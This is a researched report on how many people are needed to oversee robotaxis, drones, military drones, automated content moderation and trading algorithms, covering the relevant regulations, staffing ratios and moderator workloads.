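In 2023, San Francisco officials opposed the expansion of robotaxi services, partly because stalled cars were getting in the way of firefighters. This is a good reason for a city to care about staffing levels, which a company might prefer to set for itself. When too few agents are on duty, the company saves on wages, while much of the harm from the delay falls on other road users and emergency crews.

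Since July 2026, companies applying to test driverless cars in California have had to certify that they have enough staff on an emergency telephone line to answer police and firefighters within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation, and someone on the remote staff must be able to immobilize the car or get it moved. The California DMV also gives companies two minutes to direct their fleets away from an area that emergency officials have told them to avoid.

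The 30-second limit is more useful than a fixed ratio in one respect, because it is based on what firefighters need and lets the company work out how many people that takes. But it covers calls from officials and doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an answer. During a blackout, a company might meet the limit by moving agents from helping cars to answering phones, which would leave more cars stopped in the road.

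The state will at least learn more than Markey did. A company's safety case must cover response times for remote assistance and the average and longest communication delays. Companies that test without drivers must also file monthly reports of when and where their vehicles became immobilized. These reports could reveal a shortage of agents if cars keep getting stuck at the same busy hours. The public may not see all of this, because state law protects trade secrets.

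### Germany's technical supervisors

Germany requires much higher qualifications for the job. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, so the work is similar to that of Motional's agents. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have either an engineering degree in a relevant field, such as vehicle or electrical engineering, or a state-certified technician's qualification. They also needed a driver's license and training on the system.

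None of the seven American companies told Markey that it requires a degree, though May Mobility strongly prefers applicants with one in a related field. Herger lists Germany among the countries where Waymo plans to operate, so the company may have to recruit people with different qualifications there.

An engineer should be better at working out why a vehicle has broken down and whether it is safe to restart. A degree is less obviously useful for seeing whether a bus's lights are flashing, which is closer to what assistants do most of the time. Engineers are also harder to find and cost more, so a company that must use them for every request has a stronger reason to employ as few as possible. Waymo has most agents answer simple questions and a smaller senior team handle emergencies. This seems to match people to tasks better, as long as questions that need only a one-word answer, like the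 one in Austin, really are simple.

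## Pilots and supervisors of drones

US rules for small drones start from one pilot per aircraft. Section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations bars anyone from acting as remote pilot for more than one small drone at a time. The same limit applies to visual observers, who help the pilot watch the sky. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the limit in 2016 as part of Part 107, which covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds. The agency grouped it with its measures against losing control of an aircraft (Federal Register, 2016). The limit makes sense for pilots who steer by hand, since nobody can steer two drones well at once. It makes less sense for drones that fly their own routes, but Part 107 applies it to them too.

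An operator who wants to exceed the limit must apply to the FAA for a waiver, describing the flights and explaining why they would be safe. The FAA then attaches conditions. In one waiver that lets a single pilot fly several drones, the FAA warns that it can cancel the waiver if any condition is broken. In 2025 the FAA gave another applicant permission to fly several drones at once beyond the pilot's sight and above 400 feet.

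Audronis and Abramovitz of Tempest Droneworx, which sells control software, argue for loosening the limit in *A New Air Traffic Control*. Their software gives each drone its own altitude band and sector, and checks where the others are before sending it onward. They report no collisions in tests with up to six drones. If the radio link fails, every drone stops and hovers until a person lands it. A lone pilot would have to land them one at a time. If each landing took two minutes, the sixth drone would hover for ten minutes, draining its battery, before the pilot could start to land it. The pilot's workload is greatest when the automation fails for all the drones at once, and flights without collisions are little evidence of how well a pilot would handle that.

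### Ratios for delivery drones

Companies that deliver parcels beyond the pilot's sight need more than a Part 107 waiver. Wing, an Alphabet subsidiary, flies under an air carrier certificate and a special exemption, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2026) for its Houston service. The agency writes the detailed limits into Wing's operations specifications, which the company must get amended to expand.

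The number of aircraft per pilot is one of those limits. In Christiansburg, Virginia, where Wing started its US deliveries in 2019, each pilot could at first supervise two drones. Wing later asked to raise this to eight, and the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* covers the change's environmental effects. That review deals with matters such as noise, so it isn't evidence that one pilot can safely supervise eight drones. Wing's current limit may not be eight.

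Wing's plans for Houston show why the ratio matters to the company. AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston* describes a proposal for up to 75 sites, each with up to 24 drones and at most 400 deliveries a day. At full scale, Wing would have 1,800 drones and make 30,000 deliveries a day. If each flight took 10 minutes and Wing spread them evenly over 12 hours, about 417 drones would be in the air at any moment.

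| Drones per pilot | Pilots on duty for 417 drones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 417 |
| 2 | 209 |
| 8 | 53 |
| 20 | 21 |

Going from two drones per pilot to eight would cut the number of pilots on duty by 156, but going from eight to 20 would cut it by only 32 more. Each further increase in the ratio therefore saves less money, while giving each pilot more aircraft to deal with if something goes wrong. Real demand would peak at certain hours, when Wing would need more pilots than the table shows.

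Zipline, another delivery company, saved staff by doing without visual observers. In 2023 it received permission to deliver without them in Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. A company that has to post observers along a route may need several people for each drone, no matter how many drones each pilot can supervise. Removing the observers can therefore reduce staffing more than raising the number of drones per pilot, provided that something else reliably detects other aircraft.

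UPS Flight Forward, the delivery company's drone subsidiary, had to explain how it would replace those observers. An FAA exemption document covers its plans for a ground-based surveillance system and an operations center with several pilot stations and a supervisor station. The company also submitted a description of its operations and referred to the drone's flight manual. Such documents show how a company has organized the work and what equipment its pilots have. The company would also need trials or flight records to find out how many drones a pilot can supervise before missing something.

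The FAA has also relaxed the qualifications for these pilots. In April 2021 it allowed UPS Flight Forward to use remote pilots without commercial pilot certificates. According to AIN (2021), this could help an industry that is likely to struggle to find trained staff. Zipline also petitioned the FAA to accept a driver's license in place of a medical certificate. A commercial certificate requires many hours of flying crewed aircraft, and much of that time is spent on handling skills that are of little use to someone supervising a drone that flies itself. Knowledge of weather, airspace and radio procedure is more relevant, and a company can teach that separately.

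### The unfinished Part 108 rule

The FAA plans to replace much of this case-by-case system with Part 108, a new set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. It published a proposal on August 7, 2025, but missed the February 1, 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over whether drones or crewed aircraft should give way at low altitude.

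The agency sent a final version for White House review on July 10, 2026, but its content was not public then (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on December 3, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The staffing provisions below come from the 2025 proposal, and the final rule may differ.

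The proposal creates two jobs. An operations supervisor is responsible for the safety of the whole operation and for making sure everyone is trained. Flight coordinators oversee the drones in the air and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, but both would have to pass a government security check.

Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company, which would need a permit for lower-risk flights or an operating certificate for larger or riskier ones. The company would decide whether its staff are qualified, subject to some minimum requirements. Pilot Institute, a training company, says flight coordinators would need five hours of supervised experience on the model of drone they oversee, and another five every 12 months. They could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with 10 hours of continuous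 rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week.

Five hours is far less than Uber's minimum of three weeks for safety drivers or Motional's roughly 60 days for remote assistants. ASSURE's figure is about one unexpected event per drone per week, so a trainee who watched one drone for five hours would probably not see any. Companies that wanted new coordinators to practice handling emergencies would have to add simulated ones to their training. Companies with operating certificates would need a formal training program anyway.

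The proposal sets no maximum number of drones per coordinator, but it would prohibit companies from assigning coordinators more than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). The manufacturer would have to publish a ratio of drones to coordinators in its manual. A company would need to meet that ratio and also satisfy the agency, which would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

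The manufacturer knows best how often its drones need help, but it has a commercial reason to publish a high ratio of drones to coordinators, because drones that need fewer staff are easier to sell. It also can't know how busy the airspace will be at every customer's site. The requirement to cope with emergencies could be a stricter limit, depending on which emergencies the agency means. A coordinator with 20 drones may easily handle one failed motor but not a storm that forces all 20 to land.

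Permits would also limit the size of a company's fleet, for example to 100 drones for parcel delivery, 25 for surveying and 10 for farming. These limits don't set how many drones one person may supervise, so a delivery company with 100 drones could assign them to two coordinators or to 20. Larger companies could often avoid the fleet limit by getting an operating certificate.

| | Part 107 | Delivery under an air carrier certificate | Proposed Part 108 |
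|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the flight | Remote pilot | Remote pilot | Flight coordinator |
| Personal qualification | Remote pilot certificate | Pilot certificate, not always a commercial one | Company training, five hours' experience and a security check |
| Drones per person | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver | Set in the company's approval | No fixed number |

Some operators object that coordinators would give only high-level commands, such as an order to return to base, and could not take manual control. They argue that this removes human intervention as a safety backstop (DLA Piper, 2025). The objection is strong for a police or inspection drone with its own skilled pilot, but much weaker for a coordinator with many drones, who could fly one by hand only by neglecting the others.

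The European Union also decides most such cases individually. Its rules sort drone flights by risk into open, specific and certified categories, and most deliveries beyond the pilot's sight fall into the specific category. The operator must assess the risks to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the national aviation authority decides whether the precautions are sufficient. An operator that wants one pilot to supervise several drones must cover this in its assessment. The American proposal, Part 108, differs mainly in that it would give standard permits to whole classes of operation, which should be quicker but would leave more of the judgment to companies and manufacturers.

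### Why a NASA-sponsored group rejects a single number

A working group sponsored by NASA began by looking for the ideal or smallest number of people who could safely oversee a given number of aircraft. It was originally called the m:N Working Group, for *m* people sharing *N* aircraft, and is now the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group. Its members come from industry, universities and government. Samantha Emerson, who leads the work at the research company Aptima, says in Unmanned Airspace's *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* that the best ratio depends on the number of aircraft, how much other traffic is nearby, how large an area the person monitors and what the person has to do.

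Research presented to the group found that, in one set of operations, the amount of communication affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. For example, if every radio exchange takes 20 seconds, three drones near a busy airport that each require 20 exchanges an hour take up 20 minutes of a person's hour. Twenty drones over farmland that each require one exchange an hour take up less than seven minutes. A limit of ten drones per person would allow the airport job but forbid the farmland job, even though the farmland job is easier.

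Handovers are another reason to avoid setting a single number of drones per supervisor. One person might supervise many drones in level flight and pass each to a colleague for landing, or hand over some of them when a fault on one needs full attention. This spreads the work, but the colleague needs time to understand what the drone is doing, and no one can take over if everyone is busy at once. One of the group's teams is studying how crews should divide tasks and hand over aircraft.

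Another team is building simulations of how often people need to step in. A company could run them thousands of times before applying for approval, to test combinations of failures too rare or dangerous to try in the air. As with ASSURE's models, the company would still need to check the results in trials with real staff. A third team is developing measures of workload, performance and safety that could make such trials comparable.

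Many members of the group would benefit commercially from flexible rules. Their argument against a universal number is still sound, but it doesn't rule out a limit for a particular drone, place and task, such as the one the FAA set for Wing in Christiansburg.

### One military drone and its crew

Each Reaper, a large armed drone flown by the US Air Force, needs at least two people on duty. The pilot flies it and is responsible for firing its weapons. The sensor operator controls the cameras, keeps them on the target and guides missiles with a laser. An intelligence specialist usually works with them, and other analysts watch the video. The Air Force has traditionally stationed a separate crew near the runway for takeoff and landing, because the satellite link to a distant control station adds a delay.

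Keeping a patrol going day and night takes far more people. In the mid-2010s the Air Force's preferred staffing was ten crews per patrol, or 20 pilots and sensor operators. With one crew on duty at a time, each crew flies about 17 hours a week, or 21 if there are only eight crews. In January 2015 Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that drone pilots were flying 900 to 1,100 hours a year, which is also about 17 to 21 hours a week. Pilots of crewed aircraft flew 200 to 300 hours a year.

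The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2014 that the Air Force was operating with fewer drone crews than it considered best. The heavy workload left pilots less time for training and strained their home lives. In early 2015 the Air Force was training about 180 pilots a year and losing about 240.

In May 2015, GAO reported that, on average, only 35 percent of pilots in seven Air Force drone units had completed the training for all the missions they were supposed to be able to fly. The seven units were not a representative sample. Pilots told GAO that their units were too short-staffed for them to find time to train. The Army had waived entry requirements for about 40 percent of the drone pilots in its instructor course, so some of the people teaching new pilots had less experience than the Army thought they needed.

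The Air Force responded by cutting the number of patrols, offering retention bonuses of up to $35,000 a year and training enlisted staff to fly the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone. In June 2020 GAO found that the Air Force still had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its targets. The Air Force had also adopted a policy of giving crews regular periods away from combat, but was not tracking whether it was gaining and keeping enough people to carry out the policy.

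Those findings may not describe today's force. The Air Force retired the older Predator drone in 2018, and in 2025 it began flight tests of jet-powered drones that software flies and a fighter pilot directs. Its early plans assumed two of these drones for each fighter, which would reverse the Reaper's ratio of people to aircraft. The pilot would also be flying the fighter while directing the drones.

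### Why the ratios differ so much

A Wing pilot with eight drones supervises 16 times as many aircraft per person as a two-person Reaper crew. Including the off-duty crews needed for a continuous Reaper patrol would make this ratio ten times as large, but that comparison would be misleading.

Much of the real difference in staffing between delivery drones and Reapers comes from their tasks. A delivery drone has to reach an address and come back, and the pilot has little to do if it stays on course. A Reaper can also hold its course on autopilot, but its crew is there to watch what happens on the ground. Automating the flying therefore frees the pilot more than the sensor operator. Software that could reliably interpret the video would reduce staffing more, if commanders were willing to rely on it.

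Organizations may be unwilling to assign fewer people to each drone because of the consequences of an error. A Reaper crew that misidentifies a target may kill the wrong people, so the Air Force has a strong reason to keep people watching each aircraft. A delivery drone that can't complete its trip can usually turn back or land, though one that falls on a crowd could kill someone. Military drones don't necessarily need a large crew if the mission can succeed despite the loss of some of them, as the Fort Campbell swarm showed.

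When the task and the consequences allow one person to supervise more than one drone, the degree of automation determines how many. That number can change during a flight. A drone that needs no help over farmland may need frequent radio calls near an airport and close attention when it lowers a parcel into a garden. A company may therefore need to limit how many of a person's drones can be in those phases at once, as well as how many the person supervises in total.

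## Content moderators who check automated decisions

A social network can change how many moderators it needs by adjusting a setting in its software. The software estimates how likely each post is to break the rules, and the company decides how high the estimate must be before a person looks at the post.

According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software checks posts for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes any match. AI models can also recognize new violations, and may remove a post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a human reviewer. Posts sent for review join a queue ordered by how severe the violation would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Posts usually stay up while they wait, so those lower in the queue tend to stay visible longer before anyone reviews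 them.

The reviewer decides whether the post breaks a rule and, if so, records which one. Meta uses these records to train its models, and rechecks random samples of both human and automated decisions. If Meta removes the post, its author can appeal to Meta and then to an outside dispute body or a court. Someone who reported a post that Meta left up can appeal too.

In the first half of 2025, software made 81 percent of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU. Excluding spam, its share was 66 percent. Software made 99 percent of the spam removals but only 11 percent of those for violence and incitement, where a threat can look like a joke or a song lyric.

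### How a threshold sets the number of moderators

The number of shifts a company needs each day depends on volume, the share of posts sent to people, the time per case and the productive hours in a shift:

shifts per day = posts per day × share sent to people × seconds per case ÷ (productive hours × 3,600)

A hypothetical network receives 50 million posts a day. Its software removes posts it rates at least 90 percent likely to break a rule and leaves up those it rates below 20 percent. The rest, 1 percent of all posts, go to moderators. At 60 seconds each, these 500,000 daily cases take 8,333 hours to review. With six productive hours in a shift, the network needs 1,389 shifts a day. If each moderator works 220 days a year, it must employ about 2,300 moderators.

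The company then raises the threshold for human review from 20 to 30 percent. If 200,000 daily cases score between 20 and 30 percent, they now stay up without review. The company could also lower the threshold for automatic removal from 90 to 80 percent, which might take another 100,000 cases out of the queue. The table assumes that the scores are accurate and that moderators would have judged every case correctly.

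| Scores sent to people | Cases per day | Moderators employed | New errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–90% | 500,000 | 2,300 | None |
| 30–90% | 300,000 | 1,380 | 50,000 violations stay up |
| 30–80% | 200,000 | 920 | The same, plus 15,000 wrongful removals |

Raising the review threshold removes 40 percent of the jobs, but the company can cut them without layoffs. If a third of its moderators leave each year and it doesn't replace them, it will reach the lower staffing level in about 15 months. If it uses contractors, it can send them fewer cases. No backlog forms, because cases that no longer meet the threshold never enter the queue.

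Automating half the cases usually saves less than half the work, because software takes over the easy ones first. If the easier half take 30 seconds each and the harder half take 90, automating the easier half saves only a quarter of the hours.

### Who decides complaints

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to a platform about its moderation decisions. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. The Act doesn't define "appropriately qualified" or say that a person must read every complaint. A platform could argue that staff supervise the software adequately if they check a sample of its decisions, but the sample might not include a complaint that the software had wrongly rejected.

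Having a person read every complaint would not be very expensive. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 6.1 million complaints in the EU about removed posts and closed accounts. With the same shifts as in the example above, spending one minute on each complaint would take about 150 moderators, and spending five minutes would take about 770. Errors are also easiest to find among the decisions users complain about, since Meta restored about 35 percent of these posts and 23 percent of these accounts.

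Meta doesn't say how many complaints were read by a person. The median complaint about Facebook or Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide. Notices of illegal content on Facebook, which Meta says people always review, took 9.2 hours. The difference suggests that software settles many complaints, though Meta may also put complaints in a faster queue.

Outside dispute bodies reversed 295 of the 491 Facebook decisions they ruled on, but Meta carried out the ruling in only 32 percent of disputes. Across the major platforms, these bodies overturned 52 percent of decisions in the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, found the platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases. People choose which cases to pursue, so these reversal rates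 don't measure how often platforms are wrong overall. But platforms clearly make many errors, since users had nearly 50 million decisions overturned in two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*.

The UK's Online Safety Act makes staffing part of a platform's duty to deal with illegal content. In its codes of practice, the regulator Ofcom expects large services, and smaller ones with several kinds of risk, to set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation. These services should provide enough resources to meet the targets, allowing for surges in demand and for the languages their UK users need, and should give moderators training and suitable reference material. A service can take other measures instead if they fulfill its duties under the Act.

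Ofcom's codes set no minimum number of moderators, so a company can meet its targets with better software. But the company also chooses those targets, so if it is short of moderators, it could set targets that allow slower moderation.

### Moderators by language

Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on their moderators every six months. They must give the number of moderators for each of the EU's 24 official languages and describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support. Since July 2025 they have had to use common templates, and the first reports in that format came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

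According to Social Media Today, Meta reported about 5,900 EU moderators in the first half of 2026 for Facebook and Instagram, which had 264 million and 297 million users there respectively, and TikTok reported 3,738 for 189 million users. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported 6,024 moderators who work on material in any language. These totals don't show how few people work in the smaller languages. Meta's figures for the first half of 2025 show the differences between languages, along with the share of Facebook's automated removals that Meta later reversed.

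| Language | Reviewers | Automated removals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Latvian | 3 | 10.2% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |

Latvia had 1.1 million Facebook users and three Latvian-language reviewers, or one reviewer for about every 370,000 users. Germany and Austria together had one German-language reviewer for about every 58,000 users. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes four or five people, so a threat in Latvian may have to wait until morning. Meta reduces the workload by sending nudity and other material that needs no translation to a global pool of about 4,600 reviewers.

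The reversal rate is high in Maltese, which has only one reviewer, but it is nearly the same in Italian, which has 343, so the lack of reviewers may not explain the Maltese rate. A low rate doesn't prove that the software is accurate, because Meta only reverses a removal if someone notices the mistake. Meta has no Irish-speaking reviewers, so some mistakes in Irish may go uncorrected.

Other platforms have had similar gaps. In 2024 TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish, according to Kroet (2024). According to the Daily Dot, an early X report listed one moderator each for Croatian, Dutch, Latvian and Polish, although X had 14 million users in Poland. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, which compared six platforms, found that 16 million EU users of X had no moderator for their national language, according to The Media Leader.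 It also found that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had fewer moderators than English relative to the amount users post in each language.

Platforms disclose much less about qualifications and training. Meta says its reviewers include experts in fields such as child safety and counterterrorism, and that those who handle allegedly illegal content get several weeks of training. It tests reviewers regularly but doesn't publish a pass mark. Its contractors must provide psychological support, including individual and group sessions. X promises "extensive training and refreshers" and wellness programs in its *DSA Transparency Report*. An outsider couldn't tell from either description whether a particular reviewer was qualified to decide a complaint.

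### Why the headcounts are hard to compare

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' first reports in the common format. It found that a moderator who speaks three languages may appear three times in the language figures. Meta counts all its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4 percent work exclusively in it. X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

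Some of the moderators counted in the figures also review posts from outside the EU. Meta's language figures for the first half of 2025 add up to 7,932 reviewers, about two thirds of whom worked in Spanish or Portuguese. Meta's teams in those languages review posts from around the world, so many of these reviewers probably spend much of their time on posts from Latin America. X has also said that its moderators don't work only on EU matters, according to Social Media Today.

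Companies also differ in whether they count moderators who need no particular language. YouTube's 6,024 are all of this kind, and YouTube didn't explain what they do. Meta's more recent total of 5,900 probably leaves out its global pool of 4,600, because its earlier totals are close to the sum of the language figures. Including it would nearly double the total.

Even a perfect headcount would not show how much work each moderator has. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software handled 94.1 percent of those removals without human review. The remaining 6.1 million come to about 15 per moderator per working day, but moderators do more than that because they also review posts that they decide to leave up. To compare workloads, outsiders would need to know how many cases people reviewed and how long they spent on them.

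### Speed, errors and harm

The best-known estimates of moderators' speed are several years old. In 2020 Paul Barrett of New York University reported that about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, where software and users flagged some three million items a day. If moderators reviewed every item and each worked five days a week, each handled about 280 items per shift, which allowed 77 seconds per item in six productive hours. That is plenty of time to judge an obvious nude photograph, but very little for a ten-minute video or an argument whose insults depend on local politics.

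Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. The Verge reported in 2019 that Facebook wanted a contractor's site in Phoenix to reach 95 percent accuracy, and that the site was at about 92 percent. Such scores usually measure agreement with an auditor, so a moderator who understands a dialect better than the auditor may lose points for a correct decision.

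Platforms publish accuracy figures for their software, but many are hard to interpret. According to Trujillo and colleagues, YouTube reported accuracy of 99 percent for user content but recall of only 0.15 percent, meaning that the software found only 0.15 percent of the posts that broke the rules. Both figures can be correct if about one post in a hundred breaks the rules, because software that never removed anything would then be right 99 percent of the time.

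TikTok reported recall of 93.8 percent for the second half of 2025. According to Social Media Today, TikTok's software acted on the same share of violating content without human review in that period. TikTok may therefore have reported the share of its enforcement that was automated instead of the share of violations the software found. If so, the figure does not measure how much the software missed.

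TikTok's precision was 97.6 percent. At that rate, about 2.3 million of its 98 million automated removals in the first half of 2026 would have been wrong. A moderator checking a random sample of removals would find an error in about one of every 40, and errors that rare are ones people start to miss.

Court cases provide some of the strongest evidence of psychological harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. In a Kenyan lawsuit, a psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. People who sue are not a representative sample, so these cases don't show what proportion of moderators become ill.

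Protecting moderators from harm takes extra staff. If the imaginary network cut productive time from six hours a shift to five, to allow for breaks and counseling, it would need 20 percent more moderators, or about 2,800. High turnover would add recruits who are still learning the rules. Meta's report gives neither its moderators' turnover nor the time they spend on each case, so outsiders can't check whether Meta has enough staff to allow for breaks, counseling and turnover.

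### Replacing moderators with AI

TikTok's count of EU moderators fell by 41 percent between October 2024 and the first half of 2026, from 6,354 to 3,738. Most of the fall came before 2026, and the latest count is 64 higher than the previous one. Meta's count fell by 23 percent in a single reporting period, from about 7,700 to about 5,900. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds of workers at the two companies, which are relying more on AI and moving some of the work elsewhere.

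In June 2026, Meta said that AI already did half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline refers to staff, but The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes a target of having AI handle more than 90 percent of the review workload, for specific formats, by the end of the year. Meeting that target would not necessarily let Meta replace 90 percent of its review staff. If Meta measures workload in cases and the remaining tenth take three times as long as the average, it would still need 30 percent of the reviewing hours.

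Meta's main argument for automation is that its latest AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10 percent more violations, according to a company statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). TikTok said the UK cuts it announced in August 2025 were part of a reorganization that would concentrate moderation in fewer places and use more AI. Another argument for automation is that software can review violent material, such as beheadings, that could traumatize a person.

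Some Meta employees dispute that the new system works well. They told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that communities in the Global South will suffer most, because online abuse there has turned into violence before.

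A union objected that TikTok had announced its UK moderator cuts shortly before staff were due to vote on union recognition. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed moderators are fighting the decision. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, complained that TikTok had provided no credible data showing that moderation would improve.

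The European Commission has secured Meta's commitment to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. This could expose more of the software's mistakes, but it would also add to the work of the remaining staff.

Meta's test results are the most direct evidence on the change, and they deserve some weight because people make many mistakes too. But Meta has not published the results by language, and an average can hide a system that does much better in English and worse in Latvian. Meta's figures and the employees' accounts could therefore both be accurate, though the employees can't show how common the failures are.

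Public figures on harmful content don't isolate the effect of the staff cuts. In the first half of 2026, reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38 percent from the previous half-year, while reports of hate speech on Facebook fell by about 19 percent. Either change could reflect what people posted, how readily they reported it or which rules Meta enforced. The Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a finding that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent during 2025 because of policy changes. A comparison of harmful content before and after the staff cuts would have to separate their effect from that of the new policies.

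*Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says Meta will also use AI to help estimate how much rule-breaking content people see. If the measuring software misses the same kinds of content as the software that removes posts, harmful content could increase without appearing in the estimate. Meta could guard against this by having qualified people judge a random sample of posts in every EU language twice a year. Meta would first need to find a reviewer who reads Irish. With a thousand posts in each of the 24 languages, at a minute per post, each round would take 400 hours.

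## Staff who monitor trading algorithms

Banks and trading firms use algorithms to decide when to place an order, at what price and in what size. Most professional trading now uses them, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

Algorithms send orders too fast for people to approve each one. In May 2021, a faulty system at Citigroup's London business sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one company's shares, according to *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty notice from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. If a person took five seconds to approve each order, keeping up would have taken 3,000 people, or 30 people at a hundredth of that rate.

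Firms therefore rely on automatic limits that block bad orders, alarms that alert staff to possible problems, and staff who can stop the trading. The staff depend heavily on the alarms. In the 2021 case, engineers turned off some redundant checks, and a software bug also turned off three others, including the one for duplicate orders. Citigroup's risk staff noticed nothing because the disabled check raised no alert, and extra staff waiting for the same alert would not have helped. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup had stopped the orders by 14:45, after sending more than a million.

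### From the alarm to the kill switch

The EU's main rules on this work are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. The UK kept them when it left the EU.

Suppose an algorithm that should sell 10,000 shares over a day starts selling 10,000 a minute. Automatic limits act first. RTS 6 requires limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Software must also switch off an algorithm after it has repeated itself a set number of times, and keep it off until a designated employee turns it back on. But if the firm has set these limits too loosely, the selling continues.

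RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk team to monitor its trading in real time. The trader knows what the algorithm should be doing but may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The risk team does not report to the trader and has the authority to challenge them. A firm that trades around the clock five days a week must therefore cover 120 hours twice over, which takes at least six people working 40 hours each. The firm's monitoring system must also raise alerts within five seconds of the events that trigger them.

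The five-second limit applies only to the software, while staff must respond "in a timely manner". The preamble to RTS 6 allows for "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure", so a firm could cite cost to defend a somewhat slower response.

If the staff decide that the algorithm is at fault, the firm must be able to use a kill switch to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The switch can't undo completed trades, and using it may leave the firm with half of a transaction, such as shares it has bought in one market but not yet sold in another. RTS 6 lets each firm decide who may use the switch but requires a policy on its use. Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, must have access to the switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

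A junior employee may hesitate to halt a profitable desk when an alert is ambiguous. A firm can make the decision easier by specifying when one person may stop trading without asking anyone.

Staff who look for market manipulation work at a slower pace. Their system may deliver alerts on the next trading day, so their job is more like reviewing a queue of alerts than responding to each one immediately.

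### A sufficient number of staff

Article 3 of RTS 6 requires a firm to employ "a sufficient number of staff with the necessary skills" to manage its trading algorithms. It sets no number, so a small firm and a global bank can staff differently, but inspectors have no fixed figure to check against. Exchanges have a similar duty.

The article requires staff to understand the firm's systems and algorithms, how to monitor and test them, the trading strategies behind them, and the firm's legal obligations. New recruits may learn these skills through training, and the firm must evaluate everyone's skills regularly. Risk and compliance staff must know enough to follow up automatic alerts and have enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithms.

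RTS 6 also requires an annual stress test that could help a firm work out how many people are sufficient. The firm must run its systems at twice the highest message volume, and twice the highest trade volume, of the previous six months, and it could count the alerts this produces. If 20 arrived in a minute and one person could handle two a minute, the firm would need ten people, or software that groups related alerts. Under the regulation, monitoring procedures should withstand the stress too, but firms don't have to measure how many alerts their staff can handle.

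The staffing article's wording was unchanged in the UK's published version in July 2026. In the EU, ESMA treated RTS 6 as current in a non-binding briefing in February 2026. In ESMA's view, a firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve every order, because trading is algorithmic if a computer chose any of the order's details, such as its price or timing.

ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override, from soft blocks, which warn traders but let them continue. Firms must have hard blocks. ESMA recommends that firms make traders actively override soft blocks, such as by entering the order again, and that firms alert monitoring staff when one trader triggers several.

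When an algorithm uses AI, ESMA expects the firm to be able to explain how the AI affects its decisions. This may require more expertise from compliance staff, who under RTS 6 need only a general understanding of how the algorithms work.

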